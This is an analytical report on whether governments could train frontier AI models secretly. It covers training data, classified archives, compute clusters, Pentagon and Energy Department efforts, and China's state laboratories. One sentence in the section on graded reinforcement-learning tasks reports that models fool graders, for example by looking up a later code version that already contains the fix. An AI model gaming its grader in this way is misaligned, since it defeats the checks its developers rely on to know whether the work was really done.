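Most developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* reports that more than 60% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on it. Cleaned collections are also free. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that SK Telecom, a South Korean company, refreshed the English text and code for its latest model mainly with newer releases of Nvidia's public collections. A secret program would need regular deliveries of new text, because a closed copy would become outdated. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the developers of another Korean model were still collecting data in March 2026, five months before publication.

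A program with an open-weight model and computing time can generate synthetic text without an outside supplier. Such text includes rewritten web pages and new problems with worked solutions, and the Russian model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) was trained on both. Sirovatka and colleagues report that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

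Books are harder to get in bulk, but a government could buy and scan them. *A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, mentions that Anthropic has done this. The US government also has a legal advantage, because under section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code, a copyright owner can sue it for compensation but can't get a court order to stop it from using the work. Owners who never learn of a secret copy won't sue. Paid archives are harder for a classified program to get, because the owner has to hand over the files and may ask who is buying them and why.

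Experts write model answers for pay. willdepue estimates that the labs together spend roughly $7 billion a year with data suppliers. Split evenly among five leading labs, that would be $1.4 billion each, which a government program could afford. An intermediary could hire uncleared experts for unclassified questions without telling them who the customer was.

### Graded tasks and user feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a bug so that a program passes its tests, and an automatic grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to favor the approaches that worked. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the business, found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A supplier charges four to five times as much to sell a task to only one customer.

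A program would therefore pay $20–200 million for 100,000 tasks, or up to $1 billion if they were exclusive. Mechanize, a company in the field, estimates that training takes $2,400 of computing per task, which comes to about $240 million for all of them. Suppliers often deliver tasks as self-contained software packages, many of which should run on a closed network. According to SemiAnalysis, the labs also outsource much of the routine work, such as building copies of existing websites for models to practise on. If a ban stopped the labs from training, those suppliers would lose their main customers and would probably welcome a government contract.

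Quality would be a bigger problem than price. Models find ways to fool the grader, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix, and builders need many rounds of corrections to prevent this. A task is also useful only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task, and one suggested dropping the task once the success rate reaches around 70%. A program that bought its tasks only once would soon run out of suitable ones as its models improved.

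User records are the only item in the table that a government program could neither buy nor copy. Labs can see which answers users correct or abandon and what work they bring. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' data. A chatbot with 300 million users would have about 175 times as many users as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil.

Military users may also leave less useful records. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software or build agents. The official said they could do four hours' work in 20 minutes with Claude at home. These limits may not apply to every user, since a GenAI.mil team was already training sailors to build agents in July.

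The government could ask the labs for their chat logs, but a secret program would then hold the private conversations of millions of citizens. Distilling a commercial model, or starting from an open-weight one, would indirectly give the government some of the benefit of user feedback.

### What only governments hold

**Intercepts** are foreign calls and messages that intelligence agencies collect. They would help with translation because they contain dialects, slang and military jargon that seldom appear on the web. Encryption makes much of the traffic unreadable.

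**Satellite imagery** is only partly exclusive to governments, because companies sell it too. Governments have sharper images, but their years of analysts' notes on what the images show are probably more valuable for training.

Only a few countries have nuclear test data. The United States carried out 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992, and its laboratories use the measurements to check their simulations. Those simulations produce far more data than the tests did.

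**Experimental records** at the national laboratories include measurements and failed experiments that scientists never published. Training on the failures could keep a model from suggesting experiments that have already failed.

**Source code** from agencies and contractors includes software for weapons, aircraft and old administrative systems. Contractors often keep rights to software they developed with their own money, so the government may have the code but not permission to train on it.

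### Volume and usefulness

No government publishes the size of its secret archives in tokens. The nearest public figure is the Pentagon's backlog of about 140 million paper pages, reported in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. At about 500 words, or 650 tokens, a page:

140×10^6 × 650 ≈ 9.1×10^10 tokens

That is about 0.5% of what Trinity Large trained on. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's logistics agency handles roughly 13 billion transactions. For comparison, *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that there are about 400 trillion tokens of usable public text, and willdepue estimates 300 trillion.

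| Collection | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Usable public text | 300–400 trillion | two estimates |
| Trinity Large's training text | 17 trillion | developers' figure |
| Motif 3's training text | 12.5 trillion | developers' figure |
| A.X K2's training text | 8.2 trillion | developers' figure |
| One satellite picture of all the world's land | about 2.3 trillion | half-meter pixels, 256 to a token |
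| Pentagon logistics records | about 1.3 trillion | 13 billion, assuming 100 tokens each |
| Pentagon paper backlog | about 0.09 trillion | 140 million pages, assuming 650 tokens each |

The comparison is rough, partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other common tokenizers. The Pentagon's digital files must also be far larger than its paper backlog.

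Still, a dataset's size is a poor measure of its value. The logistics records are 14 times the size of the paper backlog, but they would mostly teach a model part numbers and delivery dates, while the backlog may hold the only account of how a particular weapon failed. Seven satellite images of all the world's land would come to nearly as many tokens as Trinity Large's training text, but the later images would mostly repeat the first.

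### Rules on citizens' data and compartments

US agencies collect some information about Americans even when they target foreigners. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 require them to limit how they keep and share it. They generally have to delete unreviewed intercepts after a set period, often five years. This rule is hard to apply to a trained model, because the only dependable way to remove one message's influence is to train the model again without it.

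Other laws cover civilian records. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what agencies do with files on individuals, though intelligence agencies can exempt themselves from parts of it. Census answers can be used only for statistical purposes, and a separate law keeps tax returns confidential. None of these laws was written for AI training, so government lawyers would have to decide how each one applies. A president can rewrite an executive order alone but needs Congress to change these laws.

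Commercial suppliers sometimes add their own limits on how governments use their models. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bars mass domestic surveillance, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026). Anthropic wanted the same kind of limit, but Vincent reports that the Pentagon rejected the company's terms because it wanted to use the software for "all lawful purposes". A government that trained its own model would have no supplier to set such terms, so only the law would limit how it used the model.

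Even for a classified program, agencies can't freely pool their files. They divide the most sensitive intelligence into compartments, and a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate approval for each one. The agency that wrote a report can forbid others to pass it on. Nuclear weapons information has its own rules under the Atomic Energy Act. A training set drawn from many compartments would need the agreement of everyone who controls them.

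Poor labeling adds to the difficulty. In October 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of AI tools that help staff classify and declassify documents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). In his memo, he blames outdated procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". The Air Force, which developed the tools, has acknowledged high error rates and frequent overclassification. A limited version is due by early April 2027. Better labels would free some documents for wider use but would not remove the compartments.

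### A model as secret as its sources

Under Executive Order 13526, which set the US classification rules in 2009, a document that restates classified information takes on the classification of its source. No public rule appears to cover trained models. Since a model can repeat parts of its training text, security officers would probably treat it as having the same classification as the most sensitive material it was trained on.

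The whole department therefore couldn't safely share one such model. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raises this concern in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The safest policy is to limit use to people approved for everything in the training set. A model trained on five compartments would be open only to those approved for all five, and each added compartment would reduce the number of users. Such a model could never have the mass use that helps labs improve their products.

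Agencies can avoid much of this by leaving the weights unchanged. With retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to read. It can search only the files that an analyst's job allows, as The News' *Can AI protect classified data?* explains, so the same model can serve many offices. Retrieval works well for looking up facts but does less for skills, since a model that reads radar images badly won't improve much from a few reports about radar. Developers could also train a small set of extra weights for each compartment and load it only for approved users, though each set would be trained on only part of the data.

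### How far the Pentagon has gone

The Pentagon has put commercial models on its classified networks but isn't publicly known to have trained a large language model on classified data. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Prototypes from those contracts became the basis for tools on its classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In May 2026 it made further agreements to put AI on those networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counts seven companies in these agreements, while ExecutiveGov counts eight.

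These models process classified files but are not trained on them. The plan that became public in March 2026 would allow such training. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon meant to begin with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts for training on military data covered only older image-recognition models.

Any training on classified data would itself be secret, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that none has happened. But preparations for it look unfinished. On October 27 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. Its open questions include what facilities companies need and how they would access customers' data, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

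The Pentagon has also sought changes that need no secret data. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document called for a version of OpenAI's AI with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and the final contract omits the request. A government lawyer told Biddle that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

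Training a company's model on classified data would also tie the result to that company. By mid-September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. If it had trained a version of Claude on its files, it would still have had the files but would have needed to repeat the training on another company's model.

### Laboratory data in the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy has made more progress with scientific data, most of it for open research. Its Genesis platform offers commercial models, AI agents for simulation, and datasets from the national laboratories, according to FedScoop. Teams from 342 institutions won access in July 2026. Their largest project, worth $60 million over three years, is meant to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply.

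Darío Gil, the mission's director, said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that staff are also preparing data to train new scientific models. Teams test the platform's defenses with simulated AI attacks, and the president's order required a plan to protect the datasets. Because companies and universities share the platform, any advantage from its data won't be the government's alone, and the platform would be unsuitable for weapons data.

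### Would secret data give a government an edge?

The case that secret data gives an edge is strongest in narrow fields. willdepue argues that models do worst where little data is public, and attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused data collection. If that is right, a laboratory with the only good records in its field could train the best model for it. Engadget similarly suggests that a model trained on classified data could give better answers about situations resembling past ones that never became public. Neither article cites a test of such a model.

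General ability probably depends more on broad, plentiful text than on secret reports, which are a small, curated source. Epoch AI used to assume that about half of all high-quality data came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. It raised its estimate of the total fivefold after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better than curated sources. One founder told Barber and Denain that even mathematics tasks carry over poorly to other abilities, so tasks about missile parts seem unlikely to carry over better.

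Secret archives could become more valuable when public text runs out, which *Will we run out of data?* projects will happen around 2028. By then, though, the labs will presumably be buying more private data from companies. Language training sets have also grown about 3.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so an archive of fixed size would make up a shrinking share of each new one.

Governments might get more from their secrets by turning them into graded tasks for training AI. A weapons simulation can score a proposed design, and analysts now know the answers to old intelligence questions. Mechanize estimates that training on 10,000 such tasks would take about $24 million of computing. A laboratory could do this with a downloaded open-weight model, without a frontier training run of its own.

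## What US military, intelligence and laboratory teams have built themselves

Argonne National Laboratory trained the largest language models that a US government team is publicly known to have trained from scratch. The models, part of its AuroraGPT project, ran on the Aurora supercomputer and took about 8×10^22 FLOP each, roughly one six-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Other agencies have mostly built software around models that companies trained. Few of these teams had orders to build a frontier model, so their small output doesn't prove that the government lacks the ability.

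### AuroraGPT

TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described an early plan for a one-trillion-parameter science model. The project later planned a series of models from 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT*. The team adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 to Aurora's Intel chips but trained its own weights.

Foreman (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, a slide deck by the project's training co-lead, shows two finished runs. One model has 7 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens. The other has 2 billion parameters and learned from 7 trillion. By the rule used earlier for Trinity Large, the 7-billion model took:

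6 × 7×10^9 × 2×10^12 ≈ 8.4×10^22 FLOP

The smaller model comes to the same figure.

| Language model | Trained by | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | Argonne | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8×10^22 | by May 2025 |
| AuroraGPT-2B | Argonne | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8×10^22 | by December 2025 |
| Mula-7B | Intel, on Aurora | 7 billion (1.3 billion active) | 4 trillion | 3×10^22 | by April 2026 |
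| Mula-220B | Intel, on Aurora | 220 billion (10 billion active) | 0.1 trillion | 6×10^21 | by April 2026, stopped early |
| Trinity Large | Arcee and partners | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 1.3×10^24 | 2026 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | – | – | 5×10^26 | July 2025 |

Argonne doesn't appear to have published benchmark scores for either model, so compute is the only available comparison. GPT-4, released two years earlier, used about 250 times as much compute.

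Aurora was large enough for the job. Argonne National Laboratory trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 of the machine's 10,624 nodes. The whole machine could have finished in about 80 minutes if it had run as efficiently as xAI's cluster. Foreman blames the difficulties on new hardware, training software that lacked built-in support for it, an unstable network, and a file system that other users slowed down. Indexing the 2 trillion tokens took an hour each time until the team rewrote the code and cut it to two minutes. Argonne also called AuroraGPT a pilot project, meant partly to develop methods.

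Intel's engineers later used Aurora to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*). It scored 47.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. A model of the same design from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, scored 50.5%. The Intel team also ran a 220-billion-parameter model on about a tenth of the machine, and it kept around 90% of its speed per chip. They stopped after 100 billion tokens because they only wanted to show that it worked.

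Argonne has done much better with weather. Its AERIS model has up to 80 billion parameters, and Foreman says it beats the main European ensemble forecast and competes with Google DeepMind's GenCast. Training reached 10.2 exaflops on nearly all of Aurora, so a laboratory team can run a single job across a machine of this size. A run as large as Grok 4's would take about 19 months at that speed, compared with the 11 months estimated above from xAI's efficiency. The 19-month figure is rough because a weather model uses the hardware differently from a language model.

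### From training models to commissioning them

Rick Stevens, who led AuroraGPT, now directs ModCon, a program in which the 17 national laboratories develop AI models and data for the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026) lists 16 early model teams, for subjects such as fusion, combustion and the power grid. None is building a general-purpose frontier model. ModCon's first public release, in October 2026, was a set of instructions that help AI coding tools with scientific work, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

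The budgets are small too. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads a three-year project to build a model of the US electric grid, with $14.2 million shared among many partners, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. If the partners spent all of it renting chips at $2 an hour each, they would get about 3% of the chip-hours that xAI used for Grok 4.

The department went to Arcee, the startup behind Trinity Large, for a broader language model. The model, Genesis-Science-1, will be open-weight and designed for science. Arcee says in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that it has secured the computing and will handle both training and post-training. The laboratories are contributing knowledge, and Darío Gil said in the launch announcement from Argonne National Laboratory that the model will learn from the "real work of the national laboratories".

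Another startup, Reflection AI, will provide models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). As of August it had not released an open model, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. The department could presumably have asked Argonne to scale up AuroraGPT instead. Its choice suggests that it trusts small companies more than its own staff to train a competitive language model, though it may just want to save money.

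### Military and intelligence systems

The Air Force's NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that opened in 2024, and the Army's CamoGPT both used models from outside the government. In July 2025 the CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, described its policy as "a commercial-first approach".

In March 2026 the Army announced its own effort, Project Aria, which is meant to develop and deploy AI models and tools for soldiers, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). The article gives no model sizes, and most of the work it describes around the project adapts existing models. Sherman Williams, who invests in military AI startups, told Defense One that the startups "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI" and instead make open models usable on classified or disconnected networks. He argues that a model 85% as capable, running on a cut-off base, is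 more useful to troops than a better one in a data center they can't reach.

US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, is building systems that let operators swap one model for another. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that operators might even want an open model made in China (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). A command with a strong model of its own would have less need to switch between models.

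Less is public about the intelligence agencies. In 2023 the CIA announced a chatbot for all 18 but didn't name the model behind it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws. Competitors used commercial models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits. DARPA is not publicly known to have trained a large general-purpose language model.

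### The Pentagon's replacement for Claude

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February 2026 and gave itself six months to stop using the company's products. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models) as alternatives and had begun engineering work on them, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

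The full quotation, in eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, is about putting models into "government-owned environments". The models in question were OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok, so this is hosting, as at Los Alamos, although the shorter quotation sounded as if the Pentagon was building its own models.

Later events fit that reading. From early March, 25 heavy AI users in five regional commands compared models from OpenAI, Google and others, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The official who described the tests declined to share any scores. In May, after the new agreements for classified networks, research chief Emil Michael told Defense One (2026) that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded with any one model".

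There appears to be no public record of a budget, team, base model or test result for a large language model trained by the Pentagon itself. So far the effort has only added suppliers. Switching suppliers may have been too easy to justify building a model. Michael told Breaking Defense (2026) in March that work on the rival models was very similar and that he expected little disruption, although he called Claude particularly good at coding.

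### Who owns the classified computers

The government owns El Capitan, but companies own much of the other computing it uses for secret work. Claude first reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir ran the secure software and Amazon Web Services ran the cloud beneath it (Fortune, 2026).

Amazon and Microsoft operate data centers for Secret and Top Secret work, separate from their public clouds. The CIA signed a cloud contract with five companies in 2020, and the Pentagon signed one worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022. The agencies also have their own sites, including the National Security Agency's data center in Utah, which reportedly has 65 MW of power.

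Companies may soon own far more. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, some of it in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions. If Amazon built all of that and filled it with current AI chips, it could have more than 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about 30 times as many as El Capitan has. Amazon planned to start construction in 2026, so little of it is likely to be running yet.

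Today's classified clouds probably need far fewer chips than a training cluster. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, and only in tightly controlled parts of the classified system.

For a government working without the labs, renting chips from a commercial cloud company is less of a problem than depending on the labs' models, because AWS could rent chips to a state team as easily as to Anthropic. But the government would still need the cloud company, whose staff would know that the program existed.

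### Could a secret frontier program already exist?

Entirely secret work doesn't appear in public output, but the size of a secret program can still be bounded because large clusters need chips, power and money. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* estimates that Meta's site in Utah has 151,000 H100-equivalents, 133 MW of IT power and a cost of $5 billion. That is about 0.88 kW and $33,000 per H100-equivalent. The table uses those ratios for the two smaller clusters and the earlier figures of 1.2 million H100-equivalents and $44 billion for the gigawatt cluster.

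| Trace | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1 GW (1.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 9 MW | 88 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Peak power with cooling | 11–12 MW | 105–125 MW | 1,200–1,400 MW |
| Cost to build | $0.33 billion | $3.3 billion | $44 billion |
| Share of one year's intelligence budget | 0.3% | 3% | 40% |
| Share of one quarter's AI chip output | 0.2% | 2% | 27% |
| Largest nine-month run | 1.3×10^26 FLOP | 1.3×10^27 FLOP | 1.6×10^28 FLOP |
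| Compared with Grok 4 | about a quarter | 2.7 times | 32 times |

The calculations use the 2026 intelligence budget of $109 billion and the earlier chip output figure of 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter. The run sizes assume xAI's efficiency and no time spent on experiments.

A government could easily hide a cluster of 10,000 chips. It would use less than half of El Capitan's power, and a contractor could buy the chips without affecting any public sales estimate. Some agency may well have that many already. But a nine-month training run would only match Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Unless the team had unusually good methods, its model would probably be worse than one it could download for free.

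A 100,000-chip cluster is the hardest case to judge. Its cost would fit inside the intelligence budget, especially over several years, and the order would be smaller than the margin of error in most estimates of who owns AI chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centers under 100 MW, according to 404 Media. An agency could put the cluster on an existing base or split it between two sites, but it would still need a large electricity supply and cooling. At Eagle Mountain, the blur of moving fans and the cars parked outside showed Epoch's analysts that two buildings were running. A close look at a government site could reveal similar signs, but most public tracking concentrates on the big companies.

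A new one-gigawatt government site would be too large to hide. It would need as much power as a large city and more than 25% of the world's quarterly chip output, and its cooling equipment would be visible from space. Even a cluster this size might not be enough to lead, because Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents two years later.

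Thermal images could help with the middle case. SatVu, which sells them, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that heat often reveals a data center starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. But an agency could run an old facility at a steady load so that a new cluster there caused no obvious change in heat.

Researchers may be harder to hide than chips, because colleagues would notice if dozens of experienced people left the labs for an employer they couldn't name. There are no public reports of such a departure. A gap in the researchers' publications would be weaker evidence, since many already work at labs that publish little.

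The agencies' behavior is also evidence against a secret government model. In August 2026 senior officials at the National Security Agency argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agency has money, mathematicians and secure computers, so it would be an obvious place for a secret program. If it had a comparable model, its officials would have had little reason to defend a company that the defense secretary was trying to remove. They might not have known about a model in another classified compartment, but a secret program that didn't help with this work would be of limited use.

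I think a small secret training effort quite likely exists, a 100,000-chip one is possible but unlikely, and a government-owned gigawatt cluster almost certainly doesn't exist.

### What these methods would miss

Rented capacity is the biggest gap in what outsiders can see. At $2 per chip-hour, the government could rent 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year for about $1.75 billion, without buying chips or building anything. The cluster would occupy about an eighth of Amazon's New Carlisle site, and satellite images wouldn't show who was using it. The cloud company would know, and so would any customer it turned away.

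If the training data were public text, the government might not need an accredited building. A front company could rent the chips openly, keeping only the real customer secret. Security officials might still object to leaving the finished weights on a commercial machine.

Satellite methods are also hard to check against secret sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested its approach on xAI's Colossus and a data center in the United Arab Emirates by comparing images with the owners' announcements. Secret sites have no such announcements. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by a non-specialist, had this problem with a Chinese military complex. It found no public evidence of large AI computing there but noted that a covert program would try to conceal it.

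All of these bounds measure only computing power. A team that discovered a much more efficient training method could do more with 10,000 chips than the table suggests, and neither chip sales nor satellite images would reveal the discovery.

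## China's state laboratories and military institutes

China's state institutes have trained larger language models than any US government team is publicly known to have trained, but the best of these models was built on one from Alibaba, a private company. The Chinese state, like the rest of the country, is shorter of accelerators than of money. The state can also order companies to work for it, so the line between a commercial lab and a government program is much less clear than in the United States.

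### The civilian institutes

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city's backing, probably has the strongest state-trained model. Intern-S1-Pro has 1 trillion parameters and is meant for both science and general use, according to the laboratory's report *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026).

The laboratory built Intern-S1-Pro from an earlier model, Intern-S1, rather than training it from scratch. According to *Intern-S1* (2025), the laboratory made that earlier model in 2025 by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 on more than 2.5 trillion additional tokens of scientific data. It then made Intern-S1-Pro by copying the model's experts until it had four times as many. The method of copying mattered, since an alternative lowered the model's score by more than 20 points after 2,000 training steps in a small test.

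The enlarged model learned from another 6 trillion tokens and uses 22 billion parameters for each token. By the rule used earlier for Trinity Large:

6 × 22×10^9 × 6×10^12 ≈ 7.9×10^23 FLOP

That is about nine times the compute used for Argonne's largest language models and a six-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. At xAI's efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, this stage would cost less than $1 million, excluding experiments, reinforcement learning and whatever Alibaba spent on the original.

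| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Qwen3-VL-235B (Alibaba) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner (science) | 55.5 | 15.3 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Biology-Instruction | 52.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 86.6 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| IMO-Answer-Bench (mathematics) | 77.3 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 86.3 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (code) | 74.3 | 85.0 | 72.0 | 87.7 |
| GAIA (agent tasks) | 77.4 | 79.9 | 47.8 | 71.1 |

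The laboratory ran these tests itself. Its model beats Kimi K2.5 on eight of nine science tests but trails it on knowledge, mathematics and code. The largest science leads are partly explained by training, because the laboratory trained its model on the dataset behind the Biology-Instruction test. The comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also favours the laboratory, since Qwen3-VL was about six months old by then. The main results leave out DeepSeek.

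Still, a state laboratory came within a few points of a leading private model on several general tests by starting from another company's work.

The Beijing Academy of AI was ahead of the private companies for a time. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The academy helped train people whose companies later overtook it. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, also helped found Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later founded Moonshot. In March 2025 the United States put the academy on the Entity List, which bars companies from selling it American technology without a license.

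Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a 2021 language model whose largest version had 200 billion parameters. The project used 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerators. The laboratory's machine had 4,096 of them at the time, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba set up in 2017, works more on computing for science than on general language models.

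None of the four appears to publish how many people work on its language models or how much the models cost, so outsiders can compare the models but not the size of the effort behind them.

### Military institutes and state-owned groups

The National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the Central Military Commission, designed the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. They led the TOP500 list in 2010 and from 2013 to 2015, respectively. The university has been on the US Entity List since 2015. It isn't publicly known to have trained a large general-purpose language model.

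In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese army's main research body, and at other institutes had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, with 13 billion parameters, to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. They added about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount of data for a language model.

In 2025 Norinco, a state-owned weapons maker, presented a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's models. China Telecom has trained its own models. In 2024 it said it had trained the 115-billion-parameter TeleChat2 entirely on Chinese chips.

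The Chinese military publishes less about its AI than the Pentagon does, so it may well have larger models than these. But the public examples suggest it borrows the best available model when it needs one.

### LineShine

LineShine, a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500 since June 2026. Its score of 2.198 exaflops is about 21% above El Capitan's, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). The ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to AI performance.

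The machine has no accelerators. Its LX2 processors are ordinary computer processors with units for matrix arithmetic built into each core. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because data no longer has to travel between a processor and a separate GPU. It helps with scientific work that switches between different kinds of calculation. For AI training, however, the chip is slow. An LX2 reaches 241 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, or about a quarter of an H100. The machine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each:

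22,680 × 2 × 241×10^12 ≈ 1.1×10^19 operations a second

That is 11 exaflops, or 11,000 H100-equivalents. The world's top-ranked supercomputer is therefore about the size of Lux for AI work and a quarter of the size of El Capitan. At the efficiency estimated for xAI's cluster, the reference run would take:

T = 5×10^26 / (11×10^18 × 0.565) ≈ 8×10^7 seconds, or about two and a half years.

Actual AI jobs have run much more slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that one reached 1.54 exaflops, about 15% of the peak for the nodes it used. At that speed, Grok 4's training run would take about ten years. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model of how atoms interact at 1.2 exaflops, or 24% of LineShine's peak in 32-bit arithmetic. That model needs an extra round of derivatives and higher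 precision than language models do, so its training speed is an imperfect guide to theirs.

Keeping the matrix units busy is hard because programmers have to move data between each LX2's 32 GB of fast memory and 256 GB of slower memory at the right moments. Better software could raise the 15%, but even perfect software could not exceed 11 exaflops.

The official results support this. On a benchmark that allows lower precision, LineShine comes fourth with 7.92 exaflops, 3.6 times its 64-bit score, which TOP500 (2026) calls "consistent with its CPU-only design". It also draws about 42 MW, or 3.8 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.88 kW at Meta's Utah site. Tom's Hardware concludes that LineShine is "not a world-leading AI training machine".

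LineShine is better evidence of self-reliance. The Shenzhen center says the processors, network, storage and system software are all Chinese, though Dongarra could not identify the processor's maker or manufacturing process.

### Zhengzhou and the national computing network

The state's most useful machine for training AI is the Sugon 8000 (or Dawning 8000) in Zhengzhou, central China, which has about 100,000 domestic accelerator cards. Sugon, the company that built it, is listed in Shanghai and affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as Chik notes. SCNet, a state-backed network operator, began testing the site in February 2026 with more than 30,000 cards (Feng, 2026). By April it had 60,000, and Sugon completed the full system on July 10, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026).

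Sugon hasn't published full specifications, but its smaller product gives a basis for an estimate. That cluster has 10,240 cards and delivers over 5 exaflops, according to Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster*. If that is a 16-bit figure, each card is worth about half an H100. The Zhengzhou site started with three of these clusters, so the same ratio probably applies:

100,000 × 0.49×10^15 ≈ 4.9×10^19 operations a second

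That is about 49,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than El Capitan. Grok 4's training run would take about seven months at xAI's efficiency.

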